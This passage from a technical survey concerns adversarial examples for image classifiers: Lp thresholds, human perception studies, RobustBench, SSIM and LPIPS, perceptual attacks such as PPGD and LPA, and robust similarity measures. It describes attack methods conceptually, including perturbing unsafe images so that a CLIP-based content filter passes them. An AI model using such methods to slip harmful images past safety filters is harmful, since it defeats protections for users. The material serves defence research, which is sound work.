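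Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted to fool a network. The animals were still easy to recognise, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each image had changed, with an L2 size of at least 15.83 and an L∞ size of at least 0.87. An Lp threshold small enough to be useful excludes such images, so a defence built around it may not handle them. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L∞ changes remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, and argues that no single, simply defined type of change is likely to be enough.

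### Small changes that people do notice

To find out whether a small Lp distance is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞. The groups add up to 399 people, although the abstract of the conference version gives 299. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from a list of ten labels. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to fool both the network and people. Because the groups were separate, nobody's answer to one version of an image could influence their answer to another.

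For L0, a team member edited 75 MNIST digits by hand while watching the network's output. For L2 and L∞, a program altered CIFAR-10 photographs, using a separate visual quality score to make changes of the same size less or more noticeable.

| Measure | Size of the change | Correct on unaltered images | Correct when altered to fool the network | Correct when altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
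| L0 | 4% to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. People who saw the edited digits rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5, so most presumably saw a clear picture of a different digit. In the other two studies, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests many of the photographs had become hard to make out.

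The CIFAR-10 studies used large thresholds, which limits what can be concluded from them. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the now-standard 8/255, and an L2 change of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted L2 limit in earlier work and chose 6 by experiment. They concede that it might be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds, but add that attacks on networks might then fail too. As an alternative, they propose setting a separate threshold for each image, which would require either an automatic method or human feedback on every image.

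Two smaller experiments compared norms with human judgement more directly. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people looked at an original and up to twenty altered versions and picked the five closest. Their ranking differed from the L1 ranking. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several norms with the point at which people begin to notice a change. None matched it, but the L3 norm, which hardly anyone uses in attacks, came closest.

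### Small changes that alter the correct answer

The definition still works when a change is visible, as long as the correct answer stays the same. This condition is called label preservation, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that violate it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program searched the dataset for the nearest image of a different digit, trying small rotations and shifts to line the two up. It then altered the original to bring it closer to that image. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

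The L0 version succeeded for 55 of the 100 digits, and the successful changes altered an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels. Under L∞, the program succeeded for 21% of digits with a limit of 0.3 and 37% with a limit of 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. With a limit of 0.4, 88% of these succeeded.

These limits are generous. With an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey. But other researchers had certified a network at 0.4, proving that it gave 87% of test images their test-set label under every change up to that size. On the 100 images from the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63%. On the 50 made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues say the proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is often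 wrong for the changed image.

Training for robustness made this problem worse. When changes of at most 0.3 altered people's answers, an undefended network agreed with the new answer in 33% of cases, while a network trained on adversarial examples of up to 0.3 agreed in none. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with increasing thresholds and found that agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the threshold rose.

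An Lp threshold can fail because the distance does not match the task. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the correct answer for x. If the threshold is above ε*, the neighbourhood contains inputs with a different correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer throughout it must get some wrong. If the threshold is at or below ε*, the definition misses any change larger than ε* that preserves the correct answer, such as a shift. No threshold avoids both problems when some changes that preserve the correct answer are larger than some that alter it.

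### Why researchers still use Lp norms

The error-region definition would avoid this mismatch, but applying it requires knowing the correct answer for every changed input. By contrast, an Lp distance is quick to compute, attack programs can efficiently search the inputs within a given distance, and two laboratories that use the same norm and threshold test against the same set of inputs.

A better measure is also hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with a task if, for every input x, all inputs with the same correct answer are closer to x than any input with a different answer. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task. With such a distance and one labelled example of each digit, we could classify any image of a digit perfectly by finding the closest example. Their objection therefore applies to every simple distance measure, including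 those that are not norms.

Lp robustness is arguably necessary for broader robustness, though not sufficient. If a change is too small to affect the correct label, a model that was right before the change and then switches its label has made a mistake. Any broader threat model that includes these small changes also includes that mistake, so a model that fails the Lp test fails the broader one too. This argument works only for thresholds small enough to preserve the correct label.

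Robustness to small Lp perturbations can be a necessary test of a classifier and still be a poor target for training. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained for L∞ thresholds below 0.1 were worse than undefended ones at recognising when the digit had changed. It helped to also train them to ignore small rotations and shifts, but networks trained for large thresholds still did worse than an undefended network.

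### RobustBench

Researchers compare Lp defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls the reference benchmark. Each Lp track fixes a dataset, a norm and a threshold. The score is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so the score is an upper bound on robustness, not a certificate. The 2021 *RobustBench* paper therefore invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

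These attacks can change the ranking. On the CIFAR-10 track with an L∞ limit of 8/255, a model called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack. As of April 2026, the lower score put it behind a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which scores 73.71%. The best-known early defence, from Madry and colleagues (2018), scores 44.04%. An ordinary undefended network labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but scores 0% under attack.

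The table gives the leading model on each of the four Lp tracks. The CIFAR-10 L∞ and RobustBench CIFAR-100 figures account for stronger attacks. The other two, from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), are based on AutoAttack alone and may be somewhat too high.

| Dataset and limit | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
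| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 categories. Bunzel found that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so progress there has been slow or researchers have stopped submitting. He also found that robust models are less accurate on unaltered images than undefended networks of identical design, by an average of 4 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 L2 track and 14 on CIFAR-100.

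*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that entries with the same threat model still differ in network design, training budget and use of artificial images, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better training method. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, trained their leading model with 300 million artificial images.

A high score under one norm also does not carry over to other attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites MultiRobustBench, a study that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at twenty strengths each. When each model faced the attack that worked best against it, accuracy was worse than random guessing.

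Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robustness on the CIFAR-10 L∞ track grows with model size and the amount of training data, and predicted that it would level off near 90%. In a small study, they showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. They attribute the human errors to attacks that changed images so much that the original labels no longer applied. If they are right, label preservation sometimes fails even at 8/255, and a model could reach 100% only by giving those images labels that people would reject.

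## Image similarity computed by models of human vision

A small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, so some researchers compute d_X with a program that imitates human vision. The output measure is still 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones. The two best-known programs are SSIM, a formula from 2004, and LPIPS, which compares how a neural network responds to the two images. In their usual forms, both violate the triangle inequality because they add up squared differences.

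### SSIM

SSIM, short for structural similarity, compares two small patches x and y from the same place in two images. Brunet, Vrscay and Wang, in *A Class of Image Metrics Based on the Structural Similarity Quality Index*, write the common version as a product, SSIM = S₁ · S₂, where

S₁ = (2x̄ȳ + c₁) / (x̄² + ȳ² + c₁) and S₂ = (2s_xy + c₂) / (s_x² + s_y² + c₂).

S₁ compares the mean brightnesses of the two patches, x̄ and ȳ. S₂ compares their patterns using their variances, s_x² and s_y², and their covariance, s_xy, which is large when both patches are bright and dark in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the denominators away from zero. The program slides a window across the images and averages the scores.

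An image patch has an SSIM of 1 with itself and close to −1 with a photographic negative that has the same mean, so the dissimilarity 1 − SSIM ranges from 0 to 2. Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, uses SSIM to evaluate attacks for which Lp norms are unsuitable, but wrongly gives the range of SSIM as 0 to 1.

This dissimilarity is symmetric, never negative, and zero only for identical patches. But it breaks the triangle inequality, for example with three patches of plain grey with brightness 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Plain patches have no pattern, so S₂ is 1, and if we ignore c₁ the dissimilarity is (x̄ − ȳ)² / (x̄² + ȳ²). It is 0.024 from the first patch to the second and 0.016 from the second to the third, but 0.077 from the first to the third.

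The squared difference in the numerator causes this, just as squaring does for distances along a line. If two steps in the same direction have lengths a and b, the square of their total length is (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, which exceeds the sum of their squares by 2ab. The discrepancy grows with more steps. The squares of a hundred steps of length 0.01 add up to 0.01, but the square of their total length is 1.

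Taking square roots makes the example satisfy the triangle inequality, since the three values become 0.156, 0.128 and 0.277. In *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index* (2012), Brunet, Vrscay and Wang prove that √(1 − S₁) is a metric on mean brightness and √(1 − S₂) is a metric on what remains of a patch after subtracting its mean. Each is only a pseudometric on whole patches, because two different patches can have the same mean or differ only in their mean. Combining the two with a suitable norm, such as any Lp norm with p ≥ 1, gives a true metric on whole patches.

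| Dissimilarity of two patches | Triangle inequality | Zero only for identical patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − S₁, or 1 − S₂ | no | no |
| √(1 − S₁), or √(1 − S₂) | yes | no |
| 1 − SSIM | no | yes |
| √(1 − S₁) + √(1 − S₂) | yes | yes |
| √(2 − S₁ − S₂) | yes | yes |

The theorem doesn't cover √(1 − SSIM), though this equals √(2 − S₁ − S₂) when the two patches have the same mean. Most common distortions, such as blur and compression, roughly preserve the mean, so the two measures usually give similar values. On 1,700 distorted images from a public test set, scores based on √(2 − S₁ − S₂) had a correlation of 0.967 with SSIM. They matched people's quality ratings slightly less well than SSIM did, because some distortions in that set change the brightness.

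Unlike a norm, these metrics give different inputs neighbourhoods of different sizes. If √(1 − S₁) is at most 0.1, a dark patch with mean 0.1 can brighten by about 0.015, while a light patch with mean 0.8 can brighten by about 0.12. SSIM was designed this way because people notice relative changes in brightness more than absolute ones. For the pattern term and a threshold below 1, the neighbourhood is a ball that is not centred on x. It is therefore convex, which makes it easier to search.

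### LPIPS

SSIM compares patches point by point, so it works poorly when part of an image moves. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) proposed learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). LPIPS passes both images through a network trained for another task, often classification, and compares the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

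At each position in a layer, the activations form a vector with one entry per channel, where a channel is the output of one learned feature detector. LPIPS scales each vector to length 1, subtracts the vectors for the two images, weights the channels, and squares the length of the result. It averages these squares over the positions in a layer and adds up the layers. In the notation of *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022), a survey, this is

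d(x, x′) = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) Σₕ,w ‖wₗ ⊙ (F̂ₗ(x) − F̂ₗ(x′))‖₂²,

where Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l, F̂ₗ is the scaled vector at position (h, w), wₗ holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

LPIPS is symmetric and never negative, but the square again breaks the triangle inequality. Suppose three images have vectors at angles of 0°, 30° and 60° at one position, and all weights are 1. The squared gap is 0.27 between neighboring vectors and 1 between the outer two, which is more than 0.27 + 0.27. Without the square, the gaps are 0.52, 0.52 and 1, which satisfy the inequality.

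Different images can also have an LPIPS of zero. Scaling removes the overall strength of the activations at each position. The weights can remove more information, because the definition in *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) only requires them to be nonnegative, and a weight of zero drops its channel from the comparison. So even the square root of LPIPS is in general only a pseudometric on images.

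To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements. For each, a person saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Network activations predicted these choices far better than SSIM did, even when the network had learned without human labels. An untrained network did much worse. They also tried fitting a function directly to the judgements, but it didn't generalise well, so their preferred version learns only the channel weights. They add that human similarity judgements may not form a metric either.

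### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used this kind of comparison to define adversarial examples. Ideally, they would allow every change that people can't see, but nobody can compute that set. They approximate it with

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where φ(x) lists all the scaled activations of a network, divided by the square root of each layer's number of positions. They call the resulting set of allowed changes the neural perceptual threat model. An image x′ in this set is adversarial for x if the classifier gives it a label other than the correct label of x.

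They call d the LPIPS distance, but unlike the original formula, it has no learned weights and doesn't square the final length. Because d is the Euclidean distance between two descriptions, it satisfies the triangle inequality and is at least a pseudometric.

The network that computes φ can be the classifier under attack or a separate one. If it is the classifier under attack, the input measure differs between classifiers, so the same ε allows different changes for each. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances computed with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, were about twice those computed with ResNet-50, a later design. They therefore used AlexNet for all their main tests.

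An attack under this threat model is harder to run than one under an Lp norm, because φ is a complicated function and the neighbourhood need not be convex. The first attack, PPGD, adapts projected gradient descent. Let g be the gradient of the classifier's error at the current image, and let J be the matrix of how strongly each activation responds to each pixel. A small step v raises the error by about g · v and moves the image a perceptual distance of about ‖Jv‖₂. For a given perceptual distance, the step that raises the error most points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, which PPGD approximates without computing the inverse.

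Suppose an image has two pixels that affect the classifier equally, so g = (1, 1), but the activations φ respond ten times as strongly to the first pixel as to the second. The best direction is then (0.01, 1), almost entirely along the second pixel. For the same perceptual distance, a step in this direction raises the error about five times as much as a step along g. The attack therefore favors changes that affect the classifier but barely change φ.

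When a step takes the image beyond ε, PPGD has to bring it back, which it can do only approximately. The same trained network, under the same threat model, labelled 45.2% of images correctly when PPGD used one method of bringing images back, but only 28.7% when it used another. The higher figure therefore reflected a weaker attack.

The second attack, LPA, lets the image leave the neighbourhood during the search but charges a penalty. It maximises

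error(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

and repeats the search with λ ten times larger whenever the result ends up outside. A final step moves any remaining offenders back inside. LPA was the stronger of the two attacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether d matches the differences people see. Participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average AlexNet distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

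This correlation is between group averages, and it hides a sizeable discrepancy between two attacks. With the same limit of ε = 0.5, people saw a difference in 9% of the PPGD pairs and 27% of the LPA pairs. They also called 4% of identical pairs different. PPGD may have left more of its images well inside the limit, but the result still means that setting ε doesn't determine how visible the changes are.

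### Training against perceptual attacks

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) repeatedly searches within ε of each training image for the image with the highest classification loss, and adjusts the classifier to label it correctly. Running LPA in full each time would be too slow, so PAT uses a faster version that skips the final step of bringing the image back within ε. Some of the images it generates for training are therefore more than ε from the originals.

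The table shows results from 2020 for ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack bends the image slightly and the recolouring attack shifts its colours. The "all four" column counts an image only if the classifier withstands all four preceding attacks. Perceptual training used none of these four attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞ 8/255 | L2 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
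|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Against the worst of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet activations | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

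Training against L∞ changes gave the best protection against L∞ changes but almost none against bending, while PAT gave moderate protection against all the attacks tested. Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation is that attacks people find about equally visible have very different Lp sizes but similar perceptual distances, so one perceptual threshold can cover them all. An L∞ threshold large enough to include the bent images would also include changes that ruin the picture.

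PAT's advantage depends on which methods it is compared with. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, PAT reached 32.5% accuracy against five attacks together, while the best rival tested reached 12.3%. But Laidlaw and colleagues left out the strongest rival method because it required too much computation. They did include it on CIFAR-10, where it came within half a percentage point of the version of PAT that uses the classifier's own activations, although PAT took a quarter of the time to train.

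The training threshold also had a large effect. Lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.4 reduced the first PAT network's "all four" score from 21.9% to 4.9%. Similarly, a network trained specifically against bending scored 53.9%, below the 64.5% of PAT with AlexNet, but reached 76.1% when Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the amount of bending in its training.

None of these networks was robust within the perceptual threat model, where LPA reduced the accuracy of even the best of them to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The absolute figures are also dated, since the leading RobustBench model scores far higher under the same L∞ limit than any network in the table. The table is useful for comparing training methods on one network design, but not for judging how robust current models are.

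### When the measure itself is fooled

A network that measures similarity can have adversarial examples of its own. Zheng points out this problem for attacks on the same network that supplies the features. The attack changes those features, so the measured difference between two images can be large even when they look the same. If this measure were used as d_X, x′ would fall outside the neighbourhood, and the definition would not count a real failure as an adversarial example.

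A measure can also make the opposite error and score two images as similar when they look different. The neighbourhood may then contain images with a different correct answer, in which case label preservation fails. Attacks make this more likely, because a search like PPGD's tends to find changes that the measure underestimates. A measure can therefore match human judgements well on ordinary distortions and still be unreliable on the images that an attack selects.

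Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested how easily an attacker can fool such measures. They used the same kind of task as Zhang and colleagues, in which the measure is used to pick which of two images is closer to a reference, but the attacker may change the reference slightly. This attack is itself an instance of the two-measure definition, with the similarity measure as the model f and its choice between the images as the output.

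One of the tested measures comes from CLIP, a model trained to give images and their captions similar embeddings. It matched people's answers on 85.1% of questions from NIGHTS, a set of human similarity judgements about synthetic images, where random guessing would match half. After L∞ changes of at most 4/255 to the reference image, it matched 0.0%.

### Measures trained to resist attack

Researchers have tried several ways to make the measure itself robust. The first, according to Croce and colleagues, was R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS trained adversarially on the human judgements that Zhang and colleagues collected. It resists attacks in tests but has no proof of robustness.

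LipSim does offer certificates. Its developers trained a new network to imitate DreamSim, a measure that combines three large image networks fine-tuned on NIGHTS. They constrained the new network so that an L2 change of size r to an image moves its embedding by at most r. If we compare embeddings by Euclidean distance, the triangle inequality implies that the image's distance to any other image also changes by at most r. Suppose a reference is 0.3 from one image and 0.9 from another. A change to the reference of size less than 0.3 can't reverse the order, because each distance changes by less than 0.3 and the gap between them is 0.6.

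Croce and colleagues report that both measures agree with people noticeably less often on unaltered images than the measures they were built from. Their approach avoids this drop in agreement. They fine-tune the image half of CLIP with L∞ attacks of up to 4/255, using one of two methods. FARE trains the network to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original network gave the clean one. TeCoA trains it to match attacked images to the names of their correct classes. They also apply FARE to DINO, an image network with no text half.

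The table shows how well each measure agrees with human choices before and during an attack. None of the measures had been fine-tuned on similarity judgements. BAPPS is the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected.

| Measure | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, L∞ 4/255 | NIGHTS, L2 3 | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, L∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
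| CLIP with FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

Robust training made the measures agree with people more often, although it normally makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Even with this training, an attacked measure is still wrong about four times in five on BAPPS, so it is far from a dependable d_X for that kind of image.

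Croce and colleagues also tried the measures in a filter that recognises sexual or violent images by their similarity to known examples. An attacker could change an unsafe image by up to 8/255 to try to make it pass as safe. Under attack, the filter was right about 75% of the time with CLIP and FARE, and less than 40% of the time with the other measures they tried.

They convert cosine similarity s into the dissimilarity √(1 − s) and note that it is a pseudometric, while 1 − s violates the triangle inequality. For embeddings scaled to length 1, 1 − s is half the squared Euclidean distance, so it violates the inequality for the same reason as SSIM and LPIPS. The square root doesn't affect their test results, which depend only on which of two images is closer.

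All these tests depend on Lp norms, which perceptual measures are meant to replace. We need a measure other than d_X to establish that a change which fooled d_X was small. Using an Lp norm for this is reasonable when changes are very small. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, people called 11% of pairs different at an L∞ limit of 4/255, not far above the 4% for identical pairs. But a measure that resists such changes may still be unreliable for bent or recoloured images, which were a main reason for wanting a perceptual measure.

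### Distance along a path of images

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use a different method to build a distance from a robust network. They want to explain a classifier's decision by showing how an image would have to change for the classifier to give a different output. This is almost the same as searching for adversarial examples, since both look for a nearby input with a different output. Zaher and colleagues argue that the choice of distance largely determines whether the search finds an explanation or an adversarial example. With a fragile measure, the nearest such image may differ only by invisible noise, while with a good measure it should differ in something a person can recognise.

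They first define the length of a very small step v from an image x. Its square is

vᵀG(x)v, with G(x) = Σₖ (1/Nₖ) Jₖᵀ Jₖ,

where Jₖ records how layer k of the robust network responds to each pixel and Nₖ is the number of activations in that layer. This is close to the quantity that limits a PPGD step, except that the network has been trained to resist attack. The length of a path is the total length of its small steps, and the distance between two images is the length of the shortest path.

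A shortest-path distance obeys the triangle inequality because the shortest path from A to C is never longer than a path from A to C through B. *Geodesics of the Structural Similarity index* (Brunet, Vass and colleagues, 2012) had earlier used shortest paths to construct metrics from SSIM.

Zaher and colleagues restrict the path to pictures that an image generator can produce. They begin with a path from the original image to an example of the desired class, then adjust the pictures in between to minimise the sum of the squared step lengths. Squaring favours a short path with evenly spaced steps. For example, going from 0 to 2 through 1 gives a sum of 1 + 1 = 2, while going through 0.5 gives 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. They then move the endpoint toward the original for as long as the classifier still gives the desired answer.

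They designed the method for explanation, and using its distance as d_X in an attack would take a lot of computation. LPIPS needs one pass through a network for each image, but a shortest-path distance requires optimising a sequence of images, and an attack would have to repeat the optimisation for every candidate x′.

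## The human observer as the measure

SSIM, LPIPS and similar programs are designed to predict what people see, but one can also ask people directly how similar two inputs are. The neighbourhood of x then contains the inputs that observers judge similar to x. People usually supply the correct answers too, so they act as both the input measure and the oracle.

### An oracle with features of its own

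Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, combine the two roles. They split both the model and the oracle into a stage that extracts features, written g₁(x) for the model and g₂(x) for the oracle, and a simple stage that makes a decision from those features. In a neural network, g₁ covers every layer before the last. When the oracle is a person reading handwritten digits, g₂ keeps the shape of the stroke and ignores the background.

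The oracle's features give an input measure d_X(x, x′) = d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)), where d₂ is a metric on features. On images it is only a pseudometric, because two images that differ only in the background have the same features. An input x′ is adversarial for x if

f(x) ≠ f(x′), c(x) = c(x′) and d_X(x, x′) < ε.

The middle condition, label preservation, requires the two inputs in each pair to have the same correct answer. A change that alters the correct answer therefore never counts as an adversarial example, but one that corrects the model's mistake still does, as under the prediction-change definition.

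The oracle can also be a machine. In one attack that Wang and colleagues describe, the oracle opens each PDF file in a virtual machine and records what the file does. This method recognises malicious files reliably but slowly, so people use a trained classifier instead.

### Strong-robustness and unnecessary features

Wang and colleagues call a model strong-robust if, with probability above 1 − η for some small η, it gives the same label to two inputs that the oracle labels alike and finds closer than ε. Their main theorem concerns models that are continuous almost everywhere, meaning that around almost every input, all inputs with close enough model features get the same label. According to the theorem, such a model is strong-robust exactly when inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the model.

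They conclude that the choice of features decides whether a model is robust:

| Features the model uses | Strong-robust? | Can it be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the oracle's | yes | yes |
| The oracle's, plus unnecessary ones | no | yes |
| Only some of the oracle's | yes | no |
| Some of the oracle's, plus unnecessary ones | no | no |

Suppose a spam filter uses two features, each between 0 and 1. Feature u is the share of advertising in the visible text, and v is the share of business vocabulary in the whole file. The oracle is a reader, who calls a message spam if u is above 0.5. The filter calls it spam if u is greater than v. If all advertisements have u = 0.8 and v = 0.2, and all business letters have u = 0.2 and v = 0.8, the filter and the reader always agree. A spammer then adds business words to an advertisement in type too small to see, which raises v to 0.9. The reader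 sees the same message as before, so d_X is 0, but the filter now delivers it.

One unnecessary feature is enough to break this filter, but not every filter. Suppose another filter classifies a message as spam if u − 0.5 is greater than 0.1 × (v − 0.5). Since v is at most 1, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.05, and an advertisement with u = 0.8 is caught whatever the spammer hides in it. Only messages with u near 0.5 are vulnerable. If v had no upper limit, as Wang and colleagues assume for features, the spammer could raise it to 4 and get the advertisement through.

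Their proof has another gap, unrelated to limits. It assumes that inputs far apart in the model's features get different labels, but continuity implies only that close inputs get the same label. Wang and colleagues themselves count a classifier as strong-robust if it gives every input the same label. Such a classifier could extract any number of unnecessary features without using any of them.

The "yes" in the table's first row is also doubtful, because ε is fixed, while continuity allows the safe distance to shrink as an input approaches the model's decision boundary. Suppose the model and the oracle both use only u, spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the model's boundary is at 0.5 and the oracle's is at 0.6. With ε = 0.1, every input with u between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of all inputs, has an adversarial example even though the features match exactly. A step of at most 0.1 takes each of these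 inputs across 0.5 without changing the oracle's answer.

Another corollary, which they nickname "norm doesn't matter", has the same weakness. If the model and the oracle share their features, the norm each one uses makes no difference to the corollary, because the same sequences of points converge under every norm on a list of n numbers. But different norms can give the same change different sizes, and in the earlier linear model the same budget did far more damage under L∞ than under L2.

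Wang and colleagues also define the oracle as noise-free and leave noisy oracles to future work, but human labels are noisy. Participants in Sharif and colleagues' study labelled 95% of unaltered digits correctly. If the other 5% were random slips, two people shown the same digit would disagree about 10% of the time, and c(x) = c(x′) would sometimes fail even when x′ is x. Researchers can reduce this problem by taking a majority vote, but then they have to decide how large a majority is enough.

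Despite these gaps, the framework plausibly explains some real failures. The PDF attack evaded two classifiers every time, and both relied on superficial features, such as whether the file had a long comment section. Wang and colleagues suggest that attacks on one network often work on others because different networks learn similar unnecessary features.

### Unnoticeable steps that add up

Under a pseudometric, if a and b are at distance zero, and b and c are too, then so are a and c. Human perception doesn't follow this rule. Weber's law, a nineteenth-century experimental finding, is that the smallest difference people notice is a fixed fraction k of the stimulus. If k is 0.1, a person can't tell a weight of 100 grams from one of 108, or 108 from 116, but can tell 100 from 116.

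*Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) proves that under Weber's law a chain of unnoticeable steps connects any two stimuli in a range. If changes under 10% go unnoticed (k = 0.1), eight steps of about 9% lead from 100 grams to 200. If indistinguishable stimuli were at distance zero, 100 grams and 200 grams would also be at distance zero from each other.

Indistinguishability can be intransitive and still fit a metric, provided the threshold for "indistinguishable" is above zero. The difference between the logarithms of two weights is a metric, and the weights within log 1.1 of x are exactly those that a person can't tell from x. The same can be done for any symmetric relation of this kind. Let the distance be 0 for identical inputs, 1 for different inputs that people can't tell apart, and 2 for all other pairs. This satisfies all four axioms, including the triangle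 inequality, because any two nonzero distances add up to at least 2, the largest possible distance. With a threshold of 1, the pairs that count as indistinguishable are exactly those that people can't tell apart.

Measured human judgements can violate the axioms of a metric. Suppose d is the share of people who report a difference, and 5% report one at each of the eight steps from 100 to 200 grams, while everyone notices the difference between 100 and 200 grams directly. The steps then add up to 0.4 but the direct dissimilarity is 1, which breaks the triangle inequality. Identical pairs don't reliably score zero either, as Laidlaw and colleagues' study showed.

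### Doppelgängers

Kamberov takes his notion of similarity from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Two inputs are indiscriminable to a person at a given time if the person cannot then use any knowledge that they are distinct. A Doppelgänger of x is a different input that is indiscriminable from x, and it is adversarial if the classifier gives the two different labels. For example, the image classifier MobileNetV2 labels one picture of a cat "tabby" and another "Persian", although most people can't tell the pictures apart. Indiscriminability is a stricter requirement than most attacks have to meet. People can easily tell many published adversarial examples from the originals, even when they would give both the same label.

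Kamberov describes nearness with a topology, a collection of "open" sets, instead of a numerical distance. He starts from the sets d(x), each containing x and all its Doppelgängers, then adds the overlap of any finite number of these sets and every union of the results. He shows that for a range of stimuli under Weber's law, no pseudometric generates this topology.

Weights from 100 to 200 grams, with k = 0.1, show why. Any weight in the range that is indiscriminable from 102 grams is also indiscriminable from 105, but 114 grams is indiscriminable from 105 and not from 102. Every open set that contains 102 therefore also contains 105, while some contain 105 and not 102. A pseudometric can't produce this one-sided relation, because pseudometrics are symmetric. But the relation comes from the edge of the range. If the weights had no lower or upper limit, overlaps of the sets d(x) would include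 every short interval, and the topology would be that of ordinary distance. The example is therefore weak evidence about stimuli far from the limits of their range.

The sets d(x) also determine which classifiers can be robust. If a classifier gives different labels to two inputs connected by a chain of Doppelgängers, then some two adjacent inputs in the chain also have different labels, which makes them adversarial Doppelgängers. A robust classifier must therefore give the same label to all inputs connected by such chains. If the chains divide the inputs into p connected groups, a robust classifier that uses m labels exists exactly when m is at most p.

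Our weights form a single group, so any rule that sorts them into "light" and "heavy" must fail to be robust somewhere. If half were brass and half wood, there would be two groups, and the only robust way to use two labels would be to separate brass from wood. Kamberov calls a classification problem "not well defined" if it has more labels than groups, and no training method can make a classifier robust on such a problem.

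Photographs may well be in this position, because the earlier path of blends from a cat to a dog is presumably a chain of Doppelgängers. Excluding blends that nobody would photograph may break the chain, but then someone has to specify which images to exclude.

### Accuracy and Doppelgängers

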